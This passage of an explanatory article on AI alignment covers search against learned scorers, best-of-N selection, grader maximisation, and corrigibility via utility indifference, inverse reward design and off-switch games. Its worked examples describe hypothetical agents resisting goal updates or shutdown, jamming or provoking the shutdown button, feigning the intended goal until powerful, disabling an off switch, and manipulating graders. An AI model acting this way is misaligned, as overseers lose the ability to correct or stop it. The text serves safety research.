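Hard search with the scorer trained on human drawer labels gave a return 76% below the cloned policy's. It opened the drawer in none of 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it in all 10 of its runs. Yet this scorer had the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons of any scorer trained, 0.97. Even a temperature of 0.1 was enough to keep the drawer shut in every run.

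The perfect scorer did better than the cloned policy on every task in the table except Hopper. In Hopper, hard search often made the robot fall too late in the run for a 20-step plan to predict. The window task was an exception in the other direction, because hard search with a learned scorer raised the return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392, regardless of how many labels the scorer had learned from.

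Accurate labels failed on the drawer because they left out the pairs that the labeller couldn't tell apart. The author who labelled the 300 pairs had marked 55 as ties. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs. When they kept only the 245 pairs that the author had decided, still ordered by true return, it never opened. The planner often has to choose between plans that differ only slightly, so it needs the information in the close pairs. In one recorded run, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

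More labels sometimes helped. With 2,000 labels from the program, hard search reached 948 on the drawer task, above the cloned policy, but only 319 on the plate task. The losses persisted when a learned world model replaced the simulator on HalfCheetah and the drawer task, and when the drawer scorer used camera images.

### How much gain a planner can guarantee

Bakshi and Bose derive a bound on how much a planner can lose by relying on its scorer. Let $S_i$ be the learned score of plan $i$ and $V_i$ its true return in the same units, so the error is $e_i = S_i - V_i$. Let $w_i$ be $N$ times the weight the planner gives to plan $i$, where $N$ is the number of plans. A plan with $w_i = 1$ has the same weight it would have without search.

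The true gain $\Delta$ is how much better the weighted plans are than the average sampled plan, and $\hat\Delta$ is the same quantity computed from the learned scores. Their difference is

$$\hat\Delta - \Delta = \frac1N\sum_i (w_i - 1)(e_i - \bar e)$$

The formula can subtract the average error $\bar e$ because the terms $w_i - 1$ add up to 0. An error that affects all the plans equally therefore does no harm. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the errors across the plans, and let

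$$s = \sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)^2}$$

This is the distance that the search has moved from equal weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the difference is at most $\sigma s$, so

$$\Delta \;\ge\; \hat\Delta - \sigma s$$

If the planner spreads its weight equally over the best $k$ plans, each has $w_i = N/k$ and the rest have 0. The average of $w_i^2$ is $N/k$, so $s = \sqrt{N/k - 1}$.

Suppose 256 plans have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. These are the expected results:

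| Plans sharing the weight | Estimated gain | Largest possible error | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 1.27 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 26 | 1.74 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 2.14 | 1.49 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 4.79 | −1.96 |

Choosing the highest-scoring plan gives the highest estimated gain but the worst guarantee. The guarantee gets worse as the number of sampled plans, $N$, grows, because the top score rises only about as fast as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, while the possible error rises with $\sqrt{N-1}$.

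The best guarantee doesn't come from equal weights on the top plans. It comes from weights that grow in proportion to how far a score exceeds a cutoff $c$:

$$w_i = \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{S_i - c}{\tau}\Big)$$

The planner adjusts the temperature $\tau$ until $\tau s = \sigma$, which it can check from its own weights. If the errors vary as much as the scores, no amount of search guarantees a gain, because the estimated gain is at most $s$ times the spread of the scores and the possible error is at least as large.

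An error of 0.3 is small, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.95 between learned and true returns across the sampled plans. The Hopper scorer had a correlation of 0.66, or an error of about 0.75. With that error, even the best half of the plans would guarantee a gain of only 0.05. The drawer scorer with 500 program labels had a correlation of 0.07, although its accuracy on held-out comparisons was 0.88. That accuracy was measured on the recorded clips, which differ from each other much more than the planner's variations on one plan do.

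The bound is pessimistic because it assumes the errors line up with the planner's preferences in the most harmful way possible. Averaged over individual states, hard search gained more than the cautious rule in ten of thirteen settings. But at its worst state in each setting, hard search lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations, and a robot that replans at every step has many chances to reach such a state. When the cautious rule was given the true size of the errors, it lost at none of the 2,042 states tested.

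The guarantee is also relative to the average sampled plan, which is usually worse than the cloned policy's own plan because of the random variations. On most tasks, they lowered return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and selection recovered only part of that. On the window task, they lowered it by 0.33 and selection added 0.7 to 1.0, which is why search helped there.

### Calibrating on the planner's own plans

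A robot has no access to the true size of its scorer's errors. In these experiments, the disagreement among an ensemble's models underestimated those errors by a factor of up to 2.8, because the models had learned from the same labels and made some of the same mistakes.

Bakshi and Bose instead took 100 pairs of plans that the planner itself had sampled, ranked each pair by true return, and counted how often the scorer agreed. If the scorer agrees on a share $c$ of the pairs, and learned and true returns follow a joint normal distribution, their correlation is

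$$\hat\rho = \sin\big(\pi(c - \tfrac12)\big)$$

The error is then $\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$ times the spread of the scores. Agreement on 90 pairs gives a correlation of 0.95 and an error of 0.31 times the spread. Agreement on 75 pairs gives 0.71 for both. With agreement on 50 or fewer, the planner gives every plan equal weight.

This rule was the safest repair they tested. It succeeded in all its runs on the drawer and the plate, with an average return of 840 on the drawer with program labels and 959 on the plate. With the human drawer labels, it did not search and scored 852. But the cloned policy scored higher on both tasks without any planning. The rule did better than the cloned policy on Hopper but worse on HalfCheetah, and it lost some of the benefit of search on the window task.

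Calibration also needs a ranking of the 100 pairs, and most of the results rank them by their true returns, which a deployed robot wouldn't have. When the author who had labelled the drawer clips also ranked the calibration pairs, the planner searched too hard and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs, compared with all 10 when the other author ranked them. If the same person does both jobs, their mistakes can enter both the scorer and the check, and then the check can't detect them. Ties caused trouble again, because each author called about 70% of the pairs too close to judge and the remaining pairs were the easy ones. Correcting for the number of ties raised the first author's result to 10 of 10.

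Collecting better labels helped most. When Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on clips of the planner's own behaviour, the return from hard search on the drawer task rose from 504 to 834. Adding an ensemble penalty raised it to 975, above the cloned policy's 898.

The work is a preprint with small networks, simulated robots and only 10 runs for most results. Its two authors supplied all the human arm labels. They also used an AI model for the experiment code and derivations, and say they reviewed everything. The bound is easy to check by hand, but the size of the losses needs to be replicated, preferably on real robots and with independent labellers.

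### Choosing the best of N responses

Best-of-$N$ sampling from a language model involves the same choice. A given response appears among the $N$ samples with probability at most $N$ times its base probability, so best-of-100 has the same bound on harm as a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this to work out how $N$ affects quality. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the scorer's mean squared error on responses from the base model. Selection can multiply that by up to $N$, so the average error on the chosen response is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt N$. Too small an $N$ has a different cost, because the samples may not include a good response. Leaving out constant factors, the expected loss compared with a better policy is at most

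$$\frac{A}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

where $A$ is larger when the base model rarely gives the responses that the better policy would. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of samples, $N = (2A/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. If $A = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 159, with a bound of 0.19. The bound is 0.67 for 16 samples and 1.0 for 10,000. If scores run from 0 to 1, a bound of 1.0 guarantees nothing.

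Huang and colleagues prove that the loss can grow this way, and that in some problems best-of-$N$ falls short of the best possible guarantee whatever $N$ is. These problems arise because $N$ controls both how many responses the method examines and how strongly it favours high scores. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, controls these separately. It uses weights of the same form as Bakshi and Bose's, with a fixed setting in place of the temperature, and draws one response according to those weights. Generating more samples makes the draw more accurate without favouring high scores more strongly. The guarantee holds however many samples the method uses, but the ideal setting depends on the scorer's error, which designers may not know.

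Huang and colleagues tested both methods with up to 8,192 responses per question. With the small language model Phi-3-Mini and the weakest of four scorers, best-of-$N$ lowered accuracy on grade-school maths problems by 5.6% relative to the model's ordinary answers, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest scorer, best-of-$N$ raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the new method, because they chose its best setting but kept $N$ at 8,192 for best-of-$N$.

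They suspect that the advantage was small because each answer was either right or wrong. In that case, their theory predicts that a well-chosen $N$ does nearly as well. Pessimism is most useful when the scorer is weak and the designers can't test at what point more samples make the results worse.

In Bakshi and Bose's robot tests, even a small search could lower the return. With a scorer trained on 500 pairs, choosing the best of 16 noisy actions gave a return of 530 on the drawer task, compared with 755 for a single noisy action. With a scorer trained on 2,000 pairs, choosing the best of $N$ actions helped at every $N$ they tried.

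### The dispute over maximising a grader

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that adjusting the search doesn't address the underlying mistake of building an agent whose only aim is to find the plan that a grader rates highest. The grader can be a person, a learned scorer or a formula. Suppose designers want an agent to make diamonds, and the grader is a group of simulated people who study each plan for years and write down how many diamonds it will produce. Among all possible plans, some would confuse or manipulate those people into writing down an enormous number. An agent that searches all plans for the highest rating will choose one of these over an honest plan for making diamonds.

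Turner sees the same problem for any goal, however simple, and takes that as evidence that the design is at fault. He doubts that designers can solve it by improving the grader as the agent improves. The common assumption that checking a plan is easier than inventing one may be false when the inventor knows how the checker works and wants a high rating. He is also sceptical of quantilizers, because someone still has to find a base distribution and a cutoff that mostly lead to real diamonds.

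Turner compares two children. One wants to work hard at school, and the other wants his mother to judge that he works hard. They behave alike at first, but as the second child gets cleverer, he finds ways to earn her approval without working. Turner wants agents like the first child, which use their values to decide what to think about and don't search every possible plan for the one with the highest rating.

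Critics reply that capable agents gain by comparing more plans. AlphaZero became far stronger than its initial policy through search, and a sensible agent keeps searching while the expected improvement is worth the computing time. If some developers don't build such agents, others may do so and outcompete them. On this view, researchers know of no safe substitute with the same abilities, so they need to find goal functions that agents can use to search for plans without doing harm.

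Turner's supporters answer that an agent that understands the optimizer's curse would limit its own search. It could predict that the highest-rated of all plans would be badly overrated, and use a method that serves its purposes better.

The evidence suggests that whether harder search helps depends on the scorer. Bakshi and Bose ran the same planner on HalfCheetah with a perfect scorer and a learned one. Going from gentle to hard search raised the return from 884 to 980 with the perfect scorer and lowered it from 480 to 262 with the learned one. AlphaZero's success is a less direct test, and it doesn't show that more search is safe with a learned scorer, because the rules of the game determine who won.

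Turner's alternative doesn't remove the problem completely, because an agent that values diamonds still has to predict which plans will produce them, and it can overestimate some plans. He accepts that people make this mistake too. For example, a researcher who picks the most promising of three projects may be slightly too optimistic about it. But Turner expects the error to stay small when an agent considers only a few ordinary plans.

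## Letting the goal function be corrected

Designers who find a fault in a goal function can usually write a better one and install it. But a planning agent scores every future with its current function, including the future in which the designers replace that function. The courier robot that throws parcels scores 0.99 per delivery because its function measures only punctuality. If the designers make the function account for damage too, the robot will drive normally, which scores 0.90 under the old function. Over 1,000 deliveries, that is a loss of 90 points. If staying away from the depot lets the robot avoid the update but makes 20 more parcels late, staying away still scores 70 points higher under the old function.

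Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have tendencies like this unless their designers explicitly counteract them. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running and keeps pursuing it, so a good plan will protect both the agent and its goal, even if nobody programmed an instinct for self-preservation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the same point in 2016 when he remarked that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

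*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that an agent can know what its designers meant and still have an incentive to resist correction. An agent that learns its programmers intended a different function still scores its plans with the one it has. It may even gain by acting as if it had the intended function until it is powerful enough to resist correction. This applies only to agents that have ways to resist. A simple program stops when someone presses a button, because it can't disable the button or talk people out of pressing it.

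### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with corrections despite these incentives. It must let its programmers change it or shut it down, and it must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and any agents it builds must be corrigible too. Soares and colleagues study the simplest correction, a shutdown button. The agent uses its normal goal function $U_N$ unless somebody presses the button, in which case it uses $U_S$, which rewards shutting down.

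The two functions are hard to balance. Suppose a normal working day is worth 10 to the courier robot, a shutdown is worth $c$, and the designers press the button on half of all days. Leaving the button alone is then worth $5 + c/2$. If jamming the button carries a penalty of 1, jamming is worth 9, so the robot does it whenever $c$ is below 8. If $c$ is above 10, the robot does better when it is shut down, so it gains by provoking the designers into pressing the button, for example by driving dangerously. The smaller the penalty for jamming, the closer $c$ has to be to 10 to avoid both problems. The right value of $c$ also changes whenever the value the robot can expect from continuing to work changes.

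A proposal called utility indifference adjusts the number automatically. When someone presses the button, the agent receives $U_S$ plus a payment that depends on its earlier action $a$:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}, a]$$

The agent now expects the same total reward whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any reward to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when told to, because nothing it does after the press affects the compensating reward.

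The agent also won't give up any utility to keep the button working. Suppose it writes software for a fleet of vans. The software scores 10 in normal use with a stop command and 10.01 without one, but without the command the vans would keep driving after a shutdown, which $U_S$ scores at −1,000. The agent leaves the command out, because the compensating term added to $U_S$ rises by enough to cancel the −1,000 and add the extra 0.01. This version of the proposal therefore fails to preserve the switch, which Arbital's encyclopedia article *Utility indifference* lists among the proposal's aims.

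The compensating reward also encourages what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, its expected score rises to 10, because the button stays unpressed only on heads and the compensating reward makes tails worth just as much. Such an agent could arrange its own shutdown after any bad luck, or do damage so that people shut it down.

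Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the news problem. They are less hopeful about the missing stop command, because an agent that acts exactly like a $U_N$-maximiser until the button is pressed can't also spend effort on preserving the button. They also reject penalties for deception, because the agent would still gain by misleading its programmers and so would search for methods that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They think designers should not build a system that runs such a search, even if they expect it to fail.

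### Treating the written function as evidence

The agents above treat their goal function as the definition of success. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the robot treat it as evidence about what the designers want. They assume that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, called the training environment. The probability that designers who really want $w$ would write the function $\tilde w$ is then

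$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta V_w(\tilde w)}}{\sum_{w'} e^{\beta V_w(w')}}$$

Here $V_w(\tilde w)$ is the value, judged by $w$, of the robot's behaviour in the training environment if it follows $\tilde w$. The sum runs over every function the designers could have written, and $\beta$ measures how well they choose. Bayes' rule then gives $P(w \mid \tilde w)$ as proportional to $P(\tilde w \mid w)\,P(w)$. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the robot has to know which alternatives the designers had and how an agent would act on each.

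Suppose the courier's designers thought the robot could only drive slowly or normally. They could have written a function that leads to either, and they chose the on-time score, which leads to normal driving. With $\beta = 50$, the formula gives:

| What the designers may want | Value of driving slowly | Value of driving normally | Chance of writing the on-time score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels on time | 0.80 | 0.90 | 99.3% |
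| Parcels on time and undamaged | 0.80 | 0.89 | 98.9% |
| Quiet streets | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.7% |

The choice nearly rules out quiet streets but gives almost no evidence on whether damage matters, so when the robot later learns to throw parcels, it should take both remaining possibilities seriously. If it gives them equal weight and maximises the average, it drives fast, which averages 0.90. If it picks the plan with the best worst case, it drives normally, which scores at least 0.89. Throwing the parcel averages 0.545 and has a worst case of 0.10, so the robot avoids it under both rules.

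Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer expects only dirt and grass, and writes a function that rewards a quick route and discourages driving on grass. The robot then encounters lava. If it takes the function literally, it drives straight through, because the function has no penalty for lava. The robot can instead treat the function as evidence of what the designer wants, but every possible weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour during training, so its belief about lava stays at its prior. If that prior makes rewards of −10, 0 and +10 per square of lava equally likely, the average is 0, and a robot that maximises the average reward still crosses the lava to save a few steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample several reward functions from its belief and choose the route with the best worst-case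 reward, which takes it around the lava.

They tested this in small grid worlds where lava covered 5% of the test maps. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even when it had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements per square. Both robots did worse when the designer scored the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. The method also helped when two sensors had agreed throughout training but disagreed in the test, and the robot went to a target that both recognised. Similarly, a courier whose tests never included a false scan could hedge between "parcel delivered" and "delivery recorded" by choosing plans that achieve both.

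The same caution makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer about them. Worst-case planning also needs a common reference point, because it compares scores from different reward functions whose zero points are arbitrary. Of the reference points they tried, the average behaviour seen in training worked best.

### Assistance games

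A robot that can ask questions or watch what people do can keep learning about the goal after its designers have finished writing the goal function. Assistance games describe this situation. A person and a robot act in the same environment and share a reward $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$, where $a_H$ and $a_R$ are their actions and $\theta$ is the goal, which only the person knows. Both try to maximise the expected discounted total of this reward, and the robot chooses its actions based on what it has seen so far.

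The person can also act to teach the agent. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person and a robot build a shape out of blocks, and the robot updates its belief about the intended shape after each of the person's moves. The person's best strategy depends on the robot's current belief, so it may help to start with a block that only the intended shape contains.

Russell argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that assistance games could be the core of a way to control superintelligent AI. A robot with a fixed goal function scores a correction as a loss, whereas a robot in an assistance game learns from it about the reward it is already trying to maximise. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, add that the robot gains nothing by deceiving the person, because its reward depends on the true goal rather than on the person's approval.

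### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when such a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and the person knows which. Acting at once is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the person allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so deferring is worth $0.7 \times 10 = 7$.

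For an action with unknown value $U$ and a person who always decides correctly, the advantage of deferring over the better alternative is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{P(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0],\;\; P(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\big\}$$

In the example, the gain from deferring is the smaller of 7 and 6. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Deferring helps because the person's decision carries information. Uncertainty alone would not be enough, because an agent that can't learn more about its reward acts exactly as if the average were certain.

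If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, deferring is worth

$$0.7 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.3 \times 20\,e = 7 - 13e$$

This is better than acting at once as long as $e$ is below $6/13$, or about 0.46. At $e = 0.5$ the person's decision is no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

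In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, which matters for planning agents because they may compare thousands of plans.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the game to many steps, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between acting and asking. The agent defers because of rewards it learns, so it doesn't need built-in uncertainty about the goal, but its deference depends on those rewards being right.

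### Objections and replies

A robot that keeps learning about the goal gradually loses its reason to defer. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. In the same example, let $p$ be the robot's probability that the action is good:

| $p$ | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring is better if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
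| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

When $p = 1$, the robot gains nothing by deferring, and any chance of human error makes deferring worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if the robot has other ways to learn, it could disable its off switch, gather the information elsewhere and decide for itself.

The usual reply is that a robot that knows what people want doesn't need an off switch for disagreements about goals. People might still know facts about the world that the robot lacks, but then the robot is uncertain about the value of its action and has a reason to defer. This reply is good if the robot's confidence is justified, but an off switch matters most when that confidence is unjustified.

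Suppose the robot sees the designers reach for the switch and believes they make mistakes 5% of the time. If it started with a 0.3 probability that its action was bad, Bayes' rule raises this to 0.89. If it started at 0.001, the probability rises to only 0.019, and the robot concludes that the designers are almost certainly mistaken. If the prior gives the true goal a probability of 0, no objection can raise it. For example, a courier robot whose prior rules out the possibility that damage matters will attribute the designers' objections to something else.

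Soares and colleagues make this objection with an agent whose programmers tell it to maximise people's internal satisfaction but leave it uncertain about how to do so. The agent will investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will still resist attempts to stop it from drugging people, because the programmers told it to learn the wrong thing. *The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further, objecting that assistance games allow uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether people have one.

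Supporters can answer part of this with wider priors and more realistic models of people. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, extend the analysis to people who reason imperfectly and can't always compare two outcomes. They still find that an AI system leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility. Uncertainty is therefore necessary, but a particular kind of uncertainty may not be enough. A wider prior helps only if it includes something close to the true goal, and nobody has a general way to check that.

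Reasoning about many goals also takes a lot of computation. Inverse reward design has to solve a planning problem for each goal function the designers could have written, which its inventors call a bottleneck. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first provably efficient methods for assistance games that repeat many times. In the long run, these methods achieve at least about 63% of the reward that the best pair of strategies would have earned. The researchers also prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. Halving the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall from the 63% level takes 16 times as many rounds. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) avoids solving a planning problem for every goal by having a language model predict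 what a person with each goal would do. The robot then compares the predictions with what the person actually did, so the accuracy of its belief about the goal depends on the accuracy of the predictions.

### Searching without knowing the goal

Laidlaw and colleagues built AssistanceZero, which combines Monte Carlo tree search with uncertainty about the goal on a much larger scale than earlier work. It helps a player build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft without being shown the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. The system chooses from over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment.

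The search uses PUCT, as AlphaZero does, with a network that also predicts the player's next action and the finished house. In each simulation, the search samples the player's actions from the network's prediction and averages the reward over the possible houses. It doesn't have to list those houses, because each correct block adds 1 to the reward and each wrong block subtracts 1, so the network only has to give probabilities for ten block types at each of 1,100 positions. Training used 100 simulations per move and testing used 20.

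These are the results over 1,000 houses with a simulated player. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method that doesn't search:

| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search in the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

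Turning off search during the test made no difference, so search helped during training, much as Hamrick and colleagues found for MuZero. This partly answers the objection about how much computation planning takes, because a robot may be able to do most of that computation before anyone uses it.

Sixteen people also built houses with the assistant, and they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an experienced human player. The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

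Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight different models of the player, and those trained with models that chose nearly perfect actions did worst. The best assistants were trained with models that imitated recorded players and used tree search to make the imitation more competent. The recordings covered only 18 sessions with five people.

The experiment provides little evidence about off switches. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior was roughly right, and nobody gave it a way to stop the player from correcting it. Changing the reward can give an assistant an incentive to prevent correction. In some of the PPO versions, Laidlaw and colleagues made learning easier by rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed. They warn that such an assistant could gain by keeping the player from building, so that it can place the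 blocks itself.
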